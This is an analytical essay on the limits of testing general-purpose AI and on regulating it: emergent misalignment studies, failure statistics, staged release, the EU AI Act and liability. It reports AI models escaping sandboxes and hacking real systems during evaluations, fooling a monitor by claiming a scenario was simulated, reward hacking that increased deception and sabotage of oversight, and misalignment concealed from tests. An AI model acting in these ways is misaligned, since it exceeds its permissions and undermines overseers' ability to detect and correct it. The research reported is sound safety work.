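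Even a perfect score measures only competence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a model's capabilities (what it would usually manage if it tried) from its propensities (what it tends to do). A model may know how to help someone build a biological weapon and still decline. Broad training is good evidence that a model can answer the battery question, but weaker evidence that an agent will respect a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task.

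Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations because of their disposition, not a lack of technical skill. Greater skill would have made the same disposition more harmful. Anthropic attributed the models' conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Before release, Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

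Good test results can also hide the wrong disposition. OpenAI cites an X-ray classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took a picture instead of the signs of disease, yet gave answers that looked right on its training data. OpenAI worries that a language model could similarly learn to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, which would look like good conduct for as long as someone was grading.

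### Narrow training with wide effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behavior on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

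The researchers then asked the model about unrelated matters. Some of its answers praised Nazis, and others gave dangerous medical advice. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the original team had selected for interesting behaviour, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. A version trained on secure code did not show the effect.

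In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result when they trained GPT-4o on bad advice in each of eight fields other than code, including health, law and mathematics. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret. One feature seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models stopped much of their bad behaviour. On this explanation, the model has learned many characters from human writing, and training it on hidden sabotage pushes it towards the kind of character who would commit sabotage.

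Later work supports this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised the rate of misaligned answers to as high as 62 percent by strengthening single features in models that had behaved well. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located the persona before any harmful training, which makes it more likely to be a cause than a by-product. The explanation is incomplete because, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out, it does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

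Other researchers have found the effect less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. In 71 percent of the affected runs, they could avoid it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. In their first experiments, a few dozen examples of good advice seemed to remove the effect and protect the model against later bad training. Most of that protection disappeared when they made the good and bad answers equally long.

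A fix for misalignment can also hide it from tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, diluted the insecure code in the training data with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 about 2 percent at most, even when nine-tenths of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as a piece of Python text, which resembles the harmful part of the training, the rates rose to 25 percent for GPT-4o and 43 percent for GPT-4.1.

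In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but almost 9 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

These experiments used deliberately harmful data, much of which most developers would filter out. In 2025, Anthropic came closer to ordinary training by studying reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut such as tricking the software that checks its code. It gave a model hints about such shortcuts and trained it on real coding tasks. According to the summary quoted by thezvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model became more broadly misaligned. Safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well on chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned on agentic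 tasks. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect, in which reward hacking increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment.

Restricting a model to one subject therefore does not restrict how fine-tuning changes its behavior. Suppose a garage fine-tunes a model on its old repair notes, some of which contain bad advice, and limits the assistant to questions about cars. The garage tests the car answers and assumes the model otherwise still behaves as its developer found. But the training may have changed how the model responds to a customer who mentions that she cannot afford the repair. A subject filter might block that conversation, but it might also let it through because it mentions a car. Someone writing down the assistant's operating limits would also have no reason to exclude a particular format or a mention of a fishing trip.

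The experiments are evidence against premise 2 when a company defines its envelope only by topic. They also make premise 1 harder to satisfy, because a developer that changes one part of a model's training cannot assume that its old results on other subjects still hold.

### People are trusted on the same terms

Patients trust new doctors whom nobody has tested on every disease, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. This objection again disputes premise 4, because people use judgment in place of an envelope. That substitution depends on human abilities going together in familiar ways, and on professionals being able to ask for help, facing personal liability and working in view of colleagues.

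Emergent misalignment weakens the first of these conditions for models. A mechanic who picks up bad habits from a careless colleague does not usually start giving criminal advice on unrelated subjects. Still, anyone who learned that a programmer had been hiding security holes in customers' software would distrust him on other matters too. A model's misconduct can similarly reflect a broader change in character, but a few thousand examples can cause that change without any sign in the model's ordinary answers.

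Employers also learn about people by asking them questions. Psychologists can check whether people who seem outgoing on a questionnaire behave that way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that researchers cannot rely on a similar link between answers and behavior in AI agents. A model asked in one paragraph whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid replacement chooses between stated options. An agent in an office would instead read about its replacement in an email, among lunch plans and fire safety documents, and would have real tools to act with. The model's answer may therefore predict little about what the agent would do.

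Developers could try to recreate the conditions that apply to humans, as Utah's prescribing pilots do by having physicians check an AI's early decisions. That works because the AI has a short list of permitted tasks. Nobody supervises a general assistant through its first few hundred cases of every kind of problem people bring to it.

### Users as testers

According to this objection, premise 4 is false because use provides the missing testing. The company releases the model, watches what goes wrong and repairs it. ChatGPT handles 18 billion messages a week, more than any laboratory could run as tests with human users.

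This works for failures that many users meet and recognise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users noticed how much it flattered them. It works much less well for rare failures. Suppose one message in a million, or 18,000 a week, concerns a particular task, and 1 percent of the answers are seriously wrong, which makes 180 bad answers a week. If one user in 20 notices and one in 50 of those reports it, the company will receive a report about every five or six weeks. If it replaces the model every two months, each version will give more than 1,500 bad answers on this task, and the company will receive one or two reports about them.

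Anthropic had records of the failures in its hacking evaluations, yet one from January 2026 went unnoticed until August. One of its monitoring tools would probably have missed the most serious incident, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the setting was a simulation, and the tool treated this as true. Results in Anthropic's later tests also varied widely between models, so the record of one version did not reliably predict how the next would behave.

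A clean record also says less about the future than it seems to. If every failure rate was equally likely before anyone used the system, then after n uses without a failure:

chance that the next m uses are also free of failure = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If the company expects as much further use as it has had so far (m = n), the chance is about one-half. If it expects ten times as much, the chance is about 9 percent.

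Bloomfield and Rushby explain how engineers can justify longer operation from the same failure-free record when they have other reasons for confidence. If careful design and verification have already made them 95 percent sure that a system has no serious faults, n hours without a failure can support about 10n more. A manufacturer can then start with a few machines and use each year's record to justify a larger fleet the next year. This method may not work for learned models, because nobody can verify them in the usual way. If use of a chat assistant grows tenfold in a year, its developer is relying on the record alone.

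For some systems, learning from failures in use is too dangerous. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) treats real-world safety testing of general-purpose robots as unsafe by definition, so developers have to rely on simulations and similar tests that they do not yet know how to trust. Where learning in use is acceptable, evidence from one setting tends to apply only there. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, concludes that findings about general-purpose AI carry over poorly between settings, so each deployment has to produce its own evidence.

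### Limits on what can go wrong

A company can also accept that its agent will meet untested situations and limit the harm it can do there, as the shop did with its daily cap on refunds. This kind of limit, a consequence bound, answers premise 4 better than the other proposals because it does not depend on the model's competence or disposition. If emergent misalignment led the refund agent to try to empty the shop's account, it still could not pay out more than $5,000 in a day.

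The protection doesn't cover bad advice or much of what an agent can do with a browser. Breadth makes the product valuable in those same cases.

### Where the conclusion is weak and where it is strong

How much the argument should worry a company depends on the deployment.

| Deployment | What does the envelope's job | How much the conclusion matters |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with a daily cap | Few tasks, and software that checks each payment | Little for payments, more for advice |
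| Coding agent in a sandbox | Isolation, automatic tests and a programmer who reviews the result | Little, until the code goes into use |
| General assistant helping with a letter | The user can read the letter and judge it | Little |
| General assistant answering health or legal questions | Not much, because the user often cannot judge the answer | A great deal |
| Agent with a browser, email and live accounts | Permissions, in part | A great deal |

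A user who can check the work tests the system as she uses it, so an untested situation takes a few minutes of her time. In the last two deployments, she may find out about a mistake only after she has missed a court deadline or the agent has sent the email.

The conclusion is most serious when a single failure would be very large and irreversible. Mass use cannot supply the missing test, because the first failure would already be the disaster, and testing cannot directly show that such a rare event is rare enough. People who fear loss of control worry about this kind of failure. Broad training reassures them least, since a more competent system with the wrong disposition would do more damage.

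The letter and the legal question can come from the same person in the same chat window. The developer cannot sort them into separate deployments beforehand, and nothing keeps one out of a product that is safe enough only for the other.

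## Who would set and enforce the limits?

Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices each deal with one kind of product. A general-purpose AI assistant drafts letters, reads leases and answers questions about insulin, and no existing regulator covers all of that. The main proposals for limiting such products rely on sector regulation, model regulation or liability.

Sector regulation limits each application. A health regulator would decide what AI may do in diagnosis, and a financial regulator what it may do in lending, whichever model is inside the product. Khlaaf's case for assessing each intended use separately supports this approach, as does McDermid and colleagues' point that hazards depend on the setting.

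Model regulation limits the model itself, through the developer's own policy or a law on the most capable ("frontier") models. Leading developers support some version of it. It suits dangers that are much the same in every application, such as help with biological weapons. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frameworks for handling such dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and notes that new laws increasingly include the frameworks in their reporting requirements.

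Under liability, governments set few limits in advance, and people who are harmed sue afterwards. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should hold developers strictly liable for some harms, even if the developers were not careless. He also wanted punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company had risked a disaster too large for it to pay for. Developers usually know their models better than regulators do, and liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

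### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines the first two approaches. It regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose AI models based on their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be part of many other products. A general-purpose AI system is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

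Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks, but nothing confines the model to those tasks. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

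The Act's stricter rules for systems depend on a system's intended purpose, defined as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and policing, or if it is part of a product, such as many medical devices, that already needs an outside safety check. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, declare how accurate the system is, allow for human oversight and write instructions that state its purpose and limits. Together, these requirements come fairly close to an operating envelope.

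The list leaves out many conversations that can go badly. It includes software that helps a judge research the law, but not an assistant that tells a tenant whether she can withhold rent.

The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules. It adopted Regulation 2026/1744 in July and published it on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also lets the Commission limit the Act where a sector's own law has similar requirements, and puts machinery under machinery law instead, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The Commission's AI Office now has a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

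### Excluding risky uses in the terms

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would make it harder for providers to avoid the high-risk rules by banning high-risk uses in their terms of service. If a provider presents its system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The provider would have to describe the limits clearly and consistently in all its materials, so a ban in the terms would not be enough if the advertising or examples promoted the banned use.

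DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. The presumption could apply to OpenAI, whose usage policy bans automated decisions in areas such as credit only if no person reviews them. Because the policy restricts this high-risk use without excluding it, OpenAI might have to meet the provider's duties or ban the use outright.

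The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission was due to issue them by 2 February, and the consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

### When a deployer widens the use

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that starts using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The online shop with the refund agent, for example, would take on these duties if it started using a general assistant for high-risk work.

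| What the shop does | Who has the provider's high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Answers questions about refunds | Nobody, since refunds are not a high-risk use |
| Ranks job applicants, although the developer clearly excludes hiring | The shop |
| Ranks job applicants with an assistant that the developer presents as fit for any office task | The developer, under the draft guidelines |
| Sells the assistant under its own name as a hiring tool | The shop |

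Normally the original provider must then cooperate with the new one and share the necessary information. But Article 25 lifts this obligation if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion therefore passes the duties to the shop and frees the developer from helping it. This is fair in that the shop ignored an instruction, but it leaves the duties with the company that knows least about the model, and regulators would have to find thousands of such shops.

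Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Under guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o praise Nazis used 6,000 examples, presumably a tiny fraction of that. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour on almost every subject without taking on any of the developer's duties.

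Other proposals divide the work by who can do it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on a risk task if it has the information and ability to do it, or has much more of both than others in the chain. The developer would look for hidden misbehaviour in the model, and the shop would test the model on the questions its customers ask. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

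Neither proposal settles who pays when both the developer and the shop could have prevented the harm. Under liability law, a court can divide the damages by fault, but only after someone has been hurt.

### Release in stages

An operating envelope can start small and widen as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's prescribing pilots. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies this approach to whole models, which must pass a safety review before they move from research to staff use and another before public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), describes the stages in detail.

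During research, the model runs in an environment cut off from the internet, because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm. Before employees use the model for real work, staff test whether it evades restrictions, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. Once employees start using it, the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before public release, staff run more tests, have outsiders test the most capable models and check the alerts from staff use. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient.

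The plan followed two escapes. In July, OpenAI models broke out of isolation during a hacking evaluation and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but most of the September delay came while people were already investigating.

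The zero-failure bound shows why small steps help. After n uses without a serious failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the next stage has g times as many uses, then:

expected serious failures in the next stage ≤ (3/n) × (g × n) = 3g

Suppose employees have sent a model 2 million messages without a serious failure, and the company then releases it to the public, who send 18 billion a week. Here g is 18 billion divided by 2 million, or 9,000, so the company cannot rule out 27,000 serious failures in the first week. If it instead expanded use tenfold at a time, it would reach that scale in four steps and risk about 30 failures at each, provided it fixed any it found before expanding further.

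This calculation assumes the public asks about the same things as the staff. OpenAI's stages expand who can use the model and what it can access, but most subjects come up all at once when the public gets access. A developer could also expand its product task by task, for example by withholding payment tools for the first few months.

OpenAI runs the reviews itself, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. Waymo also decided for itself when its cars could return to the freeways, until California intervened.

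### Laws for frontier developers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

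Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. This limit would cover one use and expire unless an agency extended it. The delay is useful only if evaluators spend it testing the model.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Lifland thinks contested decisions about blocking a model are unavoidable given the present science of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies less than the government to weigh the risks and benefits of the companies' own work.

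Other proposals borrow more directly from older industries. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that American agencies sort models into hazard levels, as they do nuclear facilities, and assign safeguards to each level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

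Existing requirements are lighter. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model. Britain's AI Security Institute is working with companies on best practice, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements".

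These laws and proposals deal mainly with catastrophic risks. A model could pass every review and still give tenants bad advice.

### Do the rules favour incumbents?

Critics argue that such rules protect the companies that ask for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

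The economic argument is that testing costs about the same for a large company as for a small one. If outside tests and audits cost $20 million per model, that would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 40 percent for one with $50 million. Incumbents also help write the standards. OpenAI, for example, plans to develop them with other frontier labs, "with or without government support".

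Legislators can reduce the advantage that rules give incumbents by exempting smaller companies. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's threshold for systemic risk counts only computing power, so a small company that trains a very large model is not exempt. Letting officials block releases could help incumbents more than requiring developers to publish, because an official can delay a newcomer for months. Sector approval also has costs, and a large company can more easily insure itself and fight lawsuits. A rule that benefits incumbents may still be worth having, as aircraft certification is.

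### What liability reaches

Liability would let companies choose their own limits and pay when those limits fail. It works best when an injury is serious and easy to trace. For a single harm, the developer can expect to pay:

expected payment = harm × chance that the victim sues and wins

If a wrong answer costs a tenant $3,000 and one victim in 50 wins a claim, the developer expects to pay $60 per wrong answer, so it has little reason to fix the problem. At the other extreme, a company worth $300 billion cannot pay for a disaster that costs $1 trillion.

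*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects the view that liability alone can ensure safety. He wants to keep liability alongside regulation, so complying with a safety law would not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that liability is a vital tool but that incentives do not line up well enough for it to work alone.

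### Models that anyone can download

Waymo could narrow its cars' ODD overnight because it controls every car, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot do the same because it does not know who has copies and cannot change them.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers five current safeguards: filtering the training data, further training to make the model refuse harmful requests, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release. Monitoring and access control largely disappear once people run the model on their own computers. Users can often undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Data filtering is harder to undo because a user has to teach the model the missing knowledge.

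Sector regulation works fairly well for downloadable models, because a hospital needs the same clearance whichever model its software contains, but it does not cover someone using a model alone at home. Regulators of the model itself have their last chance to act when the weights are published, because publication cannot be reversed. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights months later.

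If the limits are enforced through liability, a victim may be unable to identify who altered the model. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for defects.

### Customers who value breadth

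Sector regulation produces narrow products, and customers may prefer an assistant that does everything. The Commission's draft guidelines would reduce the general assistant's advantage by making it meet the high-risk rules too, unless its developer gives up high-risk uses. Model regulation mostly doesn't limit the range of subjects a model covers, which may be one reason developers find it easier to support. Liability in effect charges a developer for each subject, and the developer will keep the subjects that earn more than they cost in claims. When few victims sue, the developer pays too little for the harm.

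### Users who go elsewhere

Delegates at the MHRA's workshop feared that people would take refused questions to general chatbots. Whether a refusal reduces harm depends on what users do next. If a share s of them ask another assistant, which fails at rate f_other instead of f, then:

harm after refusing / harm before = s × f_other / f

Suppose a company restricts its assistant, and 60 percent of the people it turns away go to one that gives dangerous answers three times as often. If the rest don't ask elsewhere, the harm to this group rises by 80 percent, even though the first company's record improves. Turning away someone who wants help with a weapon reduces the expected harm, because a worse assistant makes the attempt less likely to succeed.

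If sector regulation binds medical apps but not general chatbots, users are more likely to switch to the chatbots. A frontier law would apply to all the large developers within a country's jurisdiction, so if one refused a dangerous request, the others probably would too. It would not stop the user from downloading a foreign model. Liability applies to every company that answers, but a developer is not usually liable for what happens after it refuses, so fear of lawsuits could lead it to turn away people it would have helped.
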